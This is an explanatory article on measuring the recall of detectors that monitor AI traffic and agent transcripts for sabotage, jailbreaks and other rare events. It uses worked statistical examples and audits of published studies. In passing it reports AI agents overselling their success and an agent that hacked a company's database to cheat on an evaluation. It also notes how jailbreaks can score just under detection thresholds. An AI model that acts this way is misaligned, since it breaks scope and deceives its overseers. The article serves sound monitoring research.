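# Validating a detector when true positives are rare or missing, and what can be said about its recall

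## Recall and why a test set without positives cannot measure it

Companies that run large AI systems cannot read everything that passes through them, so they build detectors, which are models that score each case and flag those above a threshold. A case may be a prompt, a conversation, or the transcript of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools). The detector may be looking for requests for help with a weapon, users at risk of suicide, or agents that sabotage their own task. For example, Google runs detectors on prompts to its Gemini models to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how these detectors were built and tested.

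Users of a detector want to know how often it raises false alarms and how many real cases it misses. Developers usually measure both on a held-out set of labelled cases, which they keep out of training and use only for testing. This works well when the set contains many real cases. For the events people worry about most, the set often contains few or none, so developers can't simply count how many the detector misses.

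### The four outcomes

Suppose a detector for sabotage by AI agents scores 1,000,000 transcripts and flags 1,000. Reviewers read all 1,000 flagged transcripts and confirm sabotage in 600, but nobody reads the other 999,000.

A positive is a transcript that contains sabotage, whether or not the detector flags it, and every other transcript is a negative. The 600 confirmed cases are true positives (TP), and the 400 false alarms are false positives (FP). Unflagged transcripts are false negatives (FN) if they contain sabotage and true negatives (TN) if they don't. The number of false negatives, *m*, is unknown, so the number of true negatives, 999,000 − *m*, is unknown too.

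| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of all positives that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 600 / (600 + *m*), unknown |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are positives | TP / (TP + FP) | 600 / 1,000 = 60% |
| False positive rate | share of negatives that the detector flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 400 / (999,400 − *m*), about 0.04% |
| False omission rate | share of unflagged cases that are positives | FN / (FN + TN) | *m* / 999,000, unknown |
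| Prevalence | share of all cases that are positives | (TP + FN) / all cases | (600 + *m*) / 1,000,000, at least 0.06% |
| Alert rate | share of all cases that the detector flags | (TP + FP) / all cases | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% |

Trying out some values of *m* shows how little the known numbers constrain recall:

| Missed (*m*) | Recall | False omission rate | Prevalence | False positive rate | Precision |
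|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.06% | 0.040% | 60% |
| 200 | 75% | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.040% | 60% |
| 5,400 | 10% | 0.54% | 0.6% | 0.040% | 60% |
| 59,400 | 1% | 5.9% | 6% | 0.043% | 60% |

Precision stays the same and the false positive rate barely changes while recall falls from perfect to almost zero. The row with 5,400 missed cases also shows why a low false omission rate is weak evidence of high recall. The detector in that row missed 90% of all sabotage, even though only about one unflagged transcript in 185 contains any.

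This situation is common. *Classifier performance estimation with unbalanced, partially labeled data* (2018) starts with an operator who investigates a case only when its score exceeds the threshold, and so does not know how many detections were missed. According to Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, social media platforms typically report precision, based on an expert audit of a sample of their enforcement decisions. The same situation helps explain this practice, because such an audit covers only posts that the platform acted on and cannot find the violations it left up.

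### A test set with no positives

Suppose the developers of the sabotage detector label 3,000 new transcripts and find no sabotage. The detector flags two of them. Its false positive rate on this set is 2 / 3,000, or 0.07%, and its alert rate is the same. Its recall is 0 / (0 + 0), which is undefined.

When a test set has no positives, *sklearn.metrics.recall_score*, from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, returns 0 with a warning by default, but the user can ask for 1 or "not a number" instead. A test file hosted by the R Project (2024) checks that a recall function in the statistical language R returns a missing value with a warning. A missing value is the right result, because a zero in a results table would suggest that the detector catches nothing and a one that it is perfect, when the data support neither conclusion. Precision is also misleading on such a test set, because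 it is zero as soon as the detector flags anything, however good the detector is.

The false positive rate is a real measurement, but it can't show on its own whether a detector catches sabotage. A detector with a threshold so high that it never fires would score 0% on these 3,000 transcripts. So would an excellent detector that fires only on sabotage, and nothing in the set can distinguish the two. Lowering a detector's threshold can raise its recall and its false positive rate but can't reduce either, and for that reason *Fundamentals of Data-Driven Approaches to Acoustic Signal Detection, Filtering, and Transformation* (2025) calls it "unscientific" to discuss one rate without the other.

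A test set without positives can still measure the false positive rate, which should be measured on cases like those the detector will see in use. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its refusals. They set thresholds to give a 5% false positive rate on a curated set of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector's rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it was attached to. A large sample of ordinary traffic with no known positives can reveal this kind of error.

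Measuring the false positive rate requires examples that really are negative. *ABSENTIA* (2026), a tool for finding security flaws in web applications, makes recall on disclosed flaws its main measure for real applications, because undisclosed flaws are unknown and so nobody can list the safe code. When positives are rare, a few hidden among the negatives usually change the false positive rate very little. In the running example, the rate stays at 0.04% even if 5,400 of the supposed negatives are undiscovered positives.

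The expected number of positives in a random labelled sample is the sample size times the prevalence. If one transcript in 10,000 contains sabotage, a sample of 3,000 transcripts should contain 3,000 × 0.0001 = 0.3 positives on average, and the chance of finding none is 0.9999 to the power 3,000, or about 74%. The developers should therefore expect to find no positives, and they learn very little when that happens. To expect ten positives, they would have to label 100,000 transcripts, which would take one reviewer about 42 forty-hour weeks at one minute per transcript.

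A real audit shows the same arithmetic at a higher prevalence. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports on 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000 that users had held with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Clinicians labeled them blind and found talk of suicide or self-injury in six, a prevalence of 1%. The detector, a language model prompted to judge conversations, flagged all six and five others. Precision was therefore 6/11, the false positive rate was 5/594, and recall was 6/6, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 100% for recall. Had the prevalence been one in 10,000, a sample of 600 would have contained 0.06 positives on average. It would almost certainly have contained none, and recall could not have been measured.

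### Why the positives are missing

What to do about an empty test set depends on how it came to be empty.

If the event is rare but does occur, more labelling will eventually find positives, particularly if reviewers can look where they are more likely. The obstacle is the amount of labelling this takes. Some kinds of misbehaviour are common enough for this approach to work. For example, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a search through 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents for conduct such as overselling success, where an agent makes overconfident or false claims about what it has achieved.

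Or the event may not have happened yet, in which case more labelling doesn't help, because a sample of any size will contain no positives. The same article mentions an internal OpenAI agent that hacked a production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Before the first incident of a given kind, a detector built to catch it has no natural positives to be tested on, meaning ones that arose in ordinary use without anyone setting out to produce them. Its developers can write positives, or put a real system in a situation that provokes the behaviour, but whether such cases resemble the eventual real ones is an open and difficult question.

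Positives can also be present in the data but unnoticed. This is the most misleading case, because the missing labels make the detector's recall look higher than it is. *SecretSifter* is a tool that looks for passwords, keys and other credentials exposed in web traffic. Its developers built their list of true cases from one language model's extractions, a check by a second model and a review by a human analyst. As *SecretSifter* (2026) acknowledges, a credential that the model and the analyst both overlooked never entered the list, so missing it did not lower any tool's measured recall. Suppose a test set holds 100 positives, the labellers notice 50, and the detector flags 45 of those and none of the rest. Its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is 45%. The error is worst when the detector and the labellers overlook the same things, which is likely when both are language models or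 when both look for the obvious version of the offence.

Finally, reviewers may disagree about whether a case is a positive, so the number of positives in a test set can depend on whose definition is used. In the Ash audit, the clinicians disagreed on 11 of 343 conversations, and Stamatis and colleagues brought in a third psychologist to settle them. The disagreement can be much larger. Tehabsim and colleagues checked by hand 40 model outputs that carried a "harmful" label from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and found that only three met a stricter standard of harm that someone could act on.

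These reasons can overlap. The sabotage detector's 600 confirmed cases show that sabotage happens and is not extremely rare. The cases it missed are unknown because nobody has read the unflagged transcripts, and some of what a reader found there would be arguable.

### High AUROC, low recall

Developers often summarise a detector with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a single number that doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from its highest value to its lowest. In the standard interpretation, which Hanley and McNeil (1982) gave for medical tests, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased subject gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For detectors, the diseased and healthy subjects correspond to positives and negatives. Random ranking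 gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The area under the ROC curve covers every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, but almost none of that range is useful when positives are rare. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, a million transcripts contain 100 positives. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms on them, so even if it caught all 100 positives, its precision would be about 1%. To reach the running example's precision of 60% with perfect recall, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.007%. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this argument in computer security to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, and complains that the field still has no clear idea how low the false alarm rate has to be.

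In general, with prevalence π:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, applied this formula to detectors of agents that an attacker has hijacked with planted instructions. One simple detector had an AUROC of 0.879, with a recall of 77% and a false positive rate of 19% at its threshold. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 7.6%, and it raises about 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, with twelve false alerts for each true one. In eleven published evaluations that they audited, the test sets with both classes contained between 16% and 86% attacks or anomalies, which mostly hides the low precision a detector would have when attacks are rare.

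A developer can always cut false alarms by raising the threshold, but this lowers recall, and the developer can hardly predict from AUROC by how much. A detector that catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 1%, and every positive from there on, has an AUROC of 0.99, but its recall is zero at the lower rates that rare events require. A detector that ranks 60% of positives above every negative and the other 40% at random has an AUROC of only 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, but it is by far the better detector for rare events because it can catch 60% of positives without a single false alarm.

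Real detectors come close to the first of these. On one family of jailbreaks against Llama-3, Tehabsim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.918 but a recall of 0.2%, or one prompt in 500, at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. Against Llama-2, the same detector caught 11% of the family at an actual false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%. The attacks' scores were bunched just under the threshold. They were higher than the scores of most harmless prompts, which made the AUROC high, but lower than those of the few harmless prompts that determine the threshold. When the target false positive rate was cut to 1%, no detector that read the model's internal signals averaged more than 42% recall across the twelve families tested. The detector with the highest average AUROC on Llama-3, 0.962, averaged 17% recall, while a simpler one with an AUROC of 0.938 averaged 42%, so anyone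 choosing between them by AUROC would have chosen the one that caught fewer attacks at that rate.

The gap is smaller in other tests. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a detector for AI agents with an AUROC of 0.957. It caught 64% of positives at a 5% false positive allowance and 74% at 10%, short of the study's preset requirement of 80%. Even the 5% allowance is generous, since it would mean about 50,000 false alarms on the million transcripts of the running example, compared with the 400 that reviewers there had to review.

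The useful figure is therefore recall at a stated false positive rate that is low enough to be acceptable and is measured on traffic like the detector's own. Kramár and colleagues also prioritized low false positives when they chose thresholds for Gemini, giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks. But their false alarm rates came largely from real traffic, and their miss rates from attacks that experts had curated or a model had generated. Real traffic alone could not have provided the miss rates, and AUROC would not have solved the problem because it also requires positives to rank.

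## What a handful of true positives can show

Suppose the developers of the sabotage detector find four transcripts that contain sabotage, and the detector flags all four. Its measured recall is 100%, but a detector with a true recall of 70% would also flag all four 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Four positives are still much better than none, because flagging all of them makes a very low recall implausible.

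To work out how low recall could be, treat each positive as an independent trial that ends in a catch or a miss. If recall is *r*, the chance of catching exactly *x* of *n* positives follows the binomial formula:

P(*x* caught) = [*n*! / (*x*! (*n* − *x*)!)] × *r*^*x* × (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *x*)

Here *n* is the number of positives only. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of 2,000 labelled texts that include 300 positives. For recall, *n* is 300, and the other 1,700 texts are not used. The formula also assumes that the known positives are a representative sample of those the detector will encounter, which depends on how they were found.

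### The exact interval

The chance of catching four out of four is *r*⁴. It is 41% if recall is 80%, and it falls to 5% if recall is 47%. A developer who rejects every value of recall that would make such a good result less than 5% likely can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that recall is at least 47%. For any number of positives, all caught, the limit solves *r*^*n* = 0.05:

lower limit = 0.05^(1/*n*)

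| Positives, all caught | One-sided 95% lower limit on recall | Lower end of the two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 47% | 40% |
| 10 | 74% | 69% |
| 30 | 90% | 88% |
| 59 | 95% | 94% |
| 299 | 99% | 98.8% |

The last column is lower because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the formula uses 0.025 instead of 0.05. The Ash audit's two-sided interval for six out of six is 54% to 100%. The one-sided lower limit for the same result is 61%, which suits someone who only wants to know how low recall might be.

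When the detector misses some positives, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson interval. Thulin (2013) explains in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that this interval contains every value that a binomial test would not reject. Its lower end is the recall at which the detector has a 2.5% chance of catching *x* or more positives, and its upper end is the recall at which it has a 2.5% chance of catching *x* or fewer.

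If a detector catches three of four positives, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its recall *r* is the solution to 4*r*³(1 − *r*) + *r*⁴ = 0.025, which is 19%. The upper end is the solution to 1 − *r*⁴ = 0.025, which is 99%. So a measured recall of 75% on four positives is compatible with a detector that misses about four-fifths of all sabotage and with one that misses almost none.

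The formula in most introductory textbooks fails on samples like these. It takes the measured proportion *p* and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is zero when the detector catches every case. Course notes from McGill University, *the 'proportion' parameter (π)* (2022), point out that five out of five then gives an interval from 100% to 100%, and call this "nonsensical". The bootstrap, which redraws samples from the observed cases, has the same defect, because redrawing from four catches and no misses produces only catches. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares how often nominal 95% intervals contain the true value. With 15 cases, the basic bootstrap interval contained it 69% of the time, while an interval that Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927 contained it 96% of the time.

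The choice of interval method matters less when there are more positives. Anglin gives the example of a detector with a measured recall of 88%. With 300 positives, the textbook interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and Wilson's is 83.8% to 91.2%. With 30, the textbook interval is 76% to 99.6% and Wilson's is 72% to 95.5%, so the textbook method makes the detector look better at both ends. In an informal search of psychology articles that used language models and reported metrics such as recall, Anglin found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

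*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) prefers Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one to Clopper–Pearson, which it considers too wide. Thulin puts the extra width at roughly 1/*n*, or about three percentage points for 30 positives. But the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true recall at least 95% of the time, whatever that recall is. For a claim that a safety detector catches most cases, an interval that is slightly too wide seems better than one that may be too narrow.

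### The rule of three

If a detector catches all *n* positives, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/*n*. For a miss rate of *q*, the chance of no misses among *n* positives is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*. After 30 catches and no misses, the upper limit is about 10%.

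Doctors know this as the rule of three, mainly from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review for drug-safety specialists, dates the idea's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats an example from the 1983 article. A contrast agent long used by radiologists causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, so this result is compatible with a risk twelve times that of the old agent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series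 of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

The rule of three sets the upper limit on the miss rate too high for very small samples. With four positives, it gives 75%, while the exact limit is 53%. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggests 3/(*n* + 1.7) instead, which is within about 1% of the exact limit for three or more positives.

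The rule also applies to the 3,000 transcripts in which the developers found no sabotage. It gives an upper limit of 3/3,000 for the prevalence of sabotage, so prevalence is probably below one in 1,000, but the detector's recall remains unknown.

### What the prior contributes

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what someone believes about recall before seeing the results, and uses the results to update it to a posterior. The prior is usually a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), because updating it takes only addition. If the detector catches *x* of *n* positives, the posterior is Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*), with mean (*a* + *x*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). So *a* and *b* act like catches and misses counted before the test.

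With no positives, the posterior is the same as the prior. A uniform prior, Beta(1,1), treats every recall from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so it would give an untested detector an "estimated recall" of 50% and a 90% interval of 5% to 95%.

If the detector catches four out of four positives, a uniform prior on recall gives a Beta(5,1) posterior. Its mean is 5/6, or 83%, and its fifth percentile is 0.05^(1/5), or 55%. The exact method gave a lower limit of 0.05^(1/4), or 47%, for the same data. The uniform prior raises the lower limit by eight percentage points because it has the same effect there as a fifth positive that the detector also caught.

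Other priors give other answers:

| Prior | Mean recall before any data | Mean after 4 out of 4 | Fifth percentile after 4 out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), a common "uninformative" choice | 50% | 90% | 64% |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 50% | 83% | 55% |
| Beta(1, 3), sceptical | 25% | 63% | 34% |

The first two rows come from priors that analysts choose to express no opinion. Winkler and colleagues show that the results from such priors differ most when one of the counts is zero, as it is for a detector that has missed nothing. They recommend basing the prior on real knowledge instead. In the contrast-agent example, a prior based on the old agent's record lowered the upper limit on the risk from 1.8% to 0.11%.

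This advice is harder to follow for recall. Developers could base a prior on the detector's results on generated positives, or on an older detector's record, but whether those results carry over to natural positives is usually what is in dispute. With a strong prior of this kind, the recall estimate would mostly reflect the developers' own assumption, and the four cases would change it only slightly.

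When there are few or no direct measurements of a detector's precision or recall, corrected counts can depend heavily on the prior. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 risk categories, then corrected the counts for the models' errors. One category had a single observation of precision, and with a uniform prior the 90% interval ran from 3% to 78%. For incidents from a database of AI harms and controversies, they had no direct measurement of recall in 16 of the 20 categories, so they used a Beta(1,101) prior, which has a mean of about 1%. A recall of 1% means about a hundred real incidents for every one found, so a very large upward correction in those categories depended on an assumption. The paper states this, but the final ranking alone does not show it.

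### Positives that resemble one another

All these limits assume that the positives are independent, but real positives often come in groups. Twenty transcripts of sabotage might come from two incidents, with ten near-identical runs of the same agent in each. If the detector catches one run, it will probably catch the other nine from that incident.

Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size. Let *m* be the number of cases in each group, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two cases in the same group. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any other two cases, and 1 if the detector always catches all of a group or none of it. The correlation multiplies the variance of the measured recall by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, so the number of independent cases that would give the same precision is

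effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

For 20 positives in two groups of ten, with ρ = 0.8, the effective sample size is 20 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 20 / 8.2, or about 2.4. If the detector catches all 20, treating the cases as independent would give a lower limit on recall of 86%. Putting 2.4 into the same formula gives about 29%. This is an approximation, but it is much closer than 86% to what two incidents can support.

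Collecting more runs of the same two incidents barely helps. Doubling each group to 20 runs raises the effective number from 2.44 to 2.47, whereas adding two new incidents with ten runs each would double it. Results within a group can be very similar. In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, the detector caught one jailbreak in 500, and all 500 belonged to one family. Someone who tested it on 500 prompts from a different family might have concluded that its recall was excellent.

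When the detector catches every positive, the outcomes don't vary, so developers can't estimate their correlation, ρ, from the data and have to assume a value. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small benchmarks with grouped questions, the textbook interval contained the true value too rarely, even with the standard correction for groups. A Bayesian model of the groups did much better, but in the main experiment its priors matched the distributions that had produced the simulated data, an advantage that developers with two real incidents wouldn't have.

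### Positives that set the threshold

A developer with ten positives might set the threshold just below the lowest-scoring one. The detector then catches all ten, but so would any detector with a threshold set this way, even one that assigns random scores, so the result can't count as a test.

Setting the threshold at the lowest score among the ten known positives also overstates recall. An eleventh positive of the same kind has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring lower than all ten, so expected recall is 91% rather than 100%. The exact lower limit of 74% still holds if the developer fixed the rule for setting the threshold in advance and used the positives for nothing else. But developers often use the same few positives to choose between detectors, prompts or training settings. The chosen detector may then do better on those ten than it would on new positives, so the limit no longer holds.

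Testing a detector on positives that weren't used to set its threshold can show that its recall is lower than intended. Abbasi and colleagues chose a threshold meant to give 80% recall for one of their detectors of hijacked agents, but recall on the test data was 68%. Recall measured on the positives used to set the threshold would have been close to 80%.

When there are so few positives, using some of them to set the threshold weakens the test of recall. With five to set the threshold and five to test it, even a perfect result supports only the claim that recall is at least 55%. It is usually better to set the threshold on negatives alone, by choosing an acceptable false positive rate, and to keep every positive for the test.

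### The cost of 59 positives

To claim a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence, developers need 59 independent positives and no misses. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, they would have to label about 590,000 randomly drawn transcripts to find that many on average. At one minute per transcript, this would take one reviewer nearly five years of 40-hour weeks. A sample of that size would still contain fewer than 59 positives almost half the time. For a 95% chance of finding enough, they would need to label about 720,000 transcripts.

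A very good detector could still fail this test. If its true recall is 99%, it has a 55% chance (0.99⁵⁹) of catching all 59 positives. Allowing for one miss while still claiming 95% recall takes 93 positives, or about 930,000 labels. Claiming 99% recall with no misses takes 299 positives, or about three million labels. The label counts assume simple random sampling, and reviewers can reduce them by focusing on items that a model rates as likely positives, as in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026).

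## Reviewing samples of flagged and unflagged cases

The developers of the sabotage detector know that 600 of its 1,000 flagged transcripts contain sabotage. They don't know how many of the 999,000 unflagged transcripts do, but they can estimate the number by reading a random sample of them. Lawyers use this method to check whether a search has found the documents relevant to a lawsuit, and email companies use it to monitor the models that sort their users' mail.

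### From two samples to an estimate of recall

The calculation has three steps:

1. Reviewers read the flagged cases, or a random sample of them. The share that are positives is the precision. Multiplying it by the number of flagged cases gives the true positives (TP).
2. Reviewers read a random sample of the unflagged cases. The share that are positives is an estimate of the false omission rate. Multiplying it by the number of unflagged cases gives the missed positives.
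3. Recall follows from the two totals:

recall = TP / (TP + unflagged cases × false omission rate)

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and find sabotage in two. The estimated false omission rate is 0.067%, which means about 666 missed positives among the 999,000 unflagged transcripts and a recall of 600 / 1,266, or 47%. This estimate is very uncertain because reviewers found only two cases. The exact 95% interval for the false omission rate is 0.008% to 0.24%, which corresponds to between 81 and about 2,400 missed positives and a recall between 20% and 88%.

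If the reviewers find no sabotage, the estimated recall is 100% however few transcripts they read. The lower limit is more informative. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the false omission rate is about 3 divided by the number of transcripts read:

| Unflagged transcripts read, none positive | Upper limit on false omission rate | Upper limit on missed positives | Lower limit on recall |
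|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 9,900 | 6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 38% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 86% |
| 95,000 | 0.003% | 32 | 95% |

Even if an audit of 300 unflagged transcripts finds no sabotage, the detector could still be missing 94% of all sabotage, because unflagged transcripts outnumber flagged ones by 999 to one.

Without the 600 confirmed cases, the developers would need to label about 98,000 transcripts at random, only slightly more than the 95,000 in the last row. At a prevalence of 0.06%, they could expect a sample of that size to contain 59 positives, enough to support a claim of 95% recall. Confirming more true positives does little to support a claim of high recall, because the uncertainty is about how many of the unflagged transcripts are positives.

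### Intervals for small samples

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies this problem for searches of large document collections, particularly in litigation. In one scenario, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it leaves behind. True recall is therefore 25%. When reviewers estimate recall by reading 100 documents from each group, their estimates average 31% over many repetitions.

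The estimate is too high on average because sampling error can raise it more than lower it. Reviewers would find three relevant documents on average in a sample of 100 unretrieved ones. If they find only one, they estimate recall at about 50%, and if they find five, at about 17%. About one time in twenty they find none and estimate recall at 100%.

Webber also points out that people who evaluate their own search and report only the point estimate have a perverse incentive to use a smaller sample, because they are less likely to find a miss. Developers who audit their own detector have the same incentive. Reporting the lower limit removes it, because a small sample gives a low limit even when it contains no misses.

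Webber recommends a Bayesian interval. For each group, the analyst starts with a prior that counts as half a positive and half a negative, then updates it with the review results to get a distribution over the number of positives in the group. The analyst then draws many random pairs of numbers, one from each distribution, and calculates recall for each pair. The interval is the middle 95% of these recall values. The method also accounts for the size of each group, so reviewing most of a group leaves little uncertainty about the rest.

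In the running example, the number of true positives is known exactly, so only the unflagged group needs a distribution. With two positives in 3,000 unflagged cases, Webber's method gives a recall interval of about 22% to 81%, somewhat narrower than the exact interval. With none in 3,000, its one-sided lower limit on recall is 48%, compared with 38% for the exact method. The difference comes from the prior. Webber chose the method because its intervals contained the true recall about 95% of the time on average across many simulated collections. For a safety claim, the more cautious exact limit again seems preferable.

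Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, give a formula that needs no simulation. Suppose reviewers find *x*₁ positives among *n*₁ flagged cases and *x*₀ among *n*₀ unflagged cases. The 95% limits on recall are

1 / (1 + (missed / TP) × exp(±1.96 × √*V*)), where *V* = 1/*x*₁ − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*x*₀ − 1/*n*₀

Here "missed" and "TP" are the estimated totals for the whole population. When misses are rare, the term 1/*x*₀ makes up most of *V*, so the interval's width depends mainly on how many misses the reviewers found. If they found none, the formula divides by zero. Shang and colleagues note that the approximation needs at least five or ten cases in each of the four outcomes, so it suits detectors with a fair number of known misses.

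### How to divide the reviewing

The same work shows how to divide a fixed number of reviews between the two groups. The odds of a proportion *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*). The split that gives the narrowest interval for recall is

flagged reviews / unflagged reviews = √(odds of the false omission rate / odds of precision)

Shang and colleagues developed this method for models that sort Yahoo's email into categories such as travel and finance, where they wanted to estimate precision and recall to within five percentage points. In their illustrative example, editors label 5,000 emails drawn at random. The model flagged 160 of them, 138 correctly, and missed 108 that it should have flagged. Precision is 86%, plus or minus 5.3 points, and recall is 56%, plus or minus 6.2, so both margins are wider than the target.

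For these figures, the best split is 284 flagged emails and 4,716 unflagged ones. The formulas then give margins of about 4.0 points for precision and 4.8 for recall, so both meet the target with the same amount of labelling. Most of the gain for recall comes from using the exact numbers of flagged and unflagged emails, which the company can count without any labelling, instead of estimating them from the sample.

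In the running example, if the detector has missed 200 positives, reviewers should read one flagged transcript for every 87 unflagged ones. Estimating recall requires reading far fewer than all 1,000 flagged transcripts, but the developers may still want to read them all because they have to act on the sabotage they find.

### A false omission rate reported as a false negative rate

Auditors can do the reviewing properly and still misdescribe the result. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, studied Moltbook, a social media site on which AI agents write the posts. They wanted to know how often agents reveal private information about their owners, such as a job, a home city or an illness. Their detector was Claude Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, which they prompted to look for such disclosures in 44,588 posts. It flagged 9,601, some with high confidence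 and some with medium. The authors then checked samples by hand:

| Group | Posts | Reviewed | Confirmed disclosures | Estimated disclosures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence flags | 6,220 | 376 | 331 (88%) | 5,476 |
| Medium-confidence flags | 3,381 | 224 | 132 (59%) | 1,992 |
| Unflagged | 34,987 | 361 | 6 (1.7%) | 582 |

The last column, which multiplies each group's size by its confirmed share, is not in the paper. The 1.7% is a false omission rate, but the paper reports it as a false negative rate (the share of disclosures that the detector missed) and concludes that missed disclosures are rare. The estimated total is 8,050 disclosures, of which the detector missed 582, or 7.2%. With only six misses found, the formula from Shang and colleagues gives a range of about 3% to 15% for this share.

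The paper gives the number of unflagged posts as 33,480 in the main text and 34,987 in an appendix. Only 34,987 adds up to 44,588 with the flagged posts. Using 33,480 would make little difference, giving 6.9% instead of 7.2%.

The choice of threshold makes a bigger difference. Luo and colleagues wanted a conservative estimate of how common disclosures are, so they kept only the high-confidence flags for their main results. The detector as they used it therefore also missed the disclosures among the medium-confidence flags, for a total of 1,992 + 582 of the 8,050, or 32%. Its recall was about 68%, but a reader who mistook the 1.7% for the share of disclosures missed would have put it at 98%. The estimate is conservative, as they intended, since they report disclosures in 14% of posts and the reviewed samples suggest about 18%.

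The paper makes a similar mistake with false alarms. It reports a 12% false positive rate for the high-confidence flags, but that figure is one minus precision. The detector's actual false positive rate at that threshold was about 2%.

These mistakes don't affect the paper's main test, because the rates it uses are the right ones for that purpose, whatever they are called. To see whether detection errors could explain their findings, Luo and colleagues randomly relabelled posts 1,000 times, turning each unflagged post into a disclosure with probability 1.7% and each high-confidence flag into a non-disclosure with probability 12%.

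They reviewed only 361 unflagged posts because an informal check had suggested few misses. To get the most precise estimate of recall from their 961 reviews, they should have reviewed about 899 unflagged posts and 62 flagged ones. That would have made the standard error behind the interval about a third smaller.

On Moltbook, where disclosures are common, the true miss rate was about four times the false omission rate. The ratio is much larger for rare events. If the sabotage detector has missed 200 positives, its miss rate is more than a thousand times its false omission rate.

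### Verification bias

Reviewers often read only the cases a detector has flagged. If the developers used the 1,000 flagged sabotage transcripts as a test set, they would calculate a recall of 100%, because all 600 positives in it were flagged, and a false positive rate of 100%, because all 400 negatives were flagged too. Any detector with at least one correct flag and one false alarm would get the same results on a test set built this way.

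Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when a test's result influences which patients get the definitive examination, as when doctors mainly biopsy patients whose scans looked suspicious. The biopsied patients then include most of the cases the scan caught but few of those it missed.

The bias remains when reviewers read some unflagged cases but pool them with the flagged ones. Suppose they read all 1,000 flagged transcripts and a random 1% of the unflagged ones, and find 600 positives among the flagged transcripts and two in the unflagged sample. Pooling gives a recall of 600 / 602, or 99.7%. But each of the two misses represents 100 unflagged transcripts, so the estimated number of missed positives is 200, and the estimated recall is 600 / 800, or 75%.

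Anthropic faced a large version of this problem in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed in an August risk report that its detectors for biological-weapons requests had not covered the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

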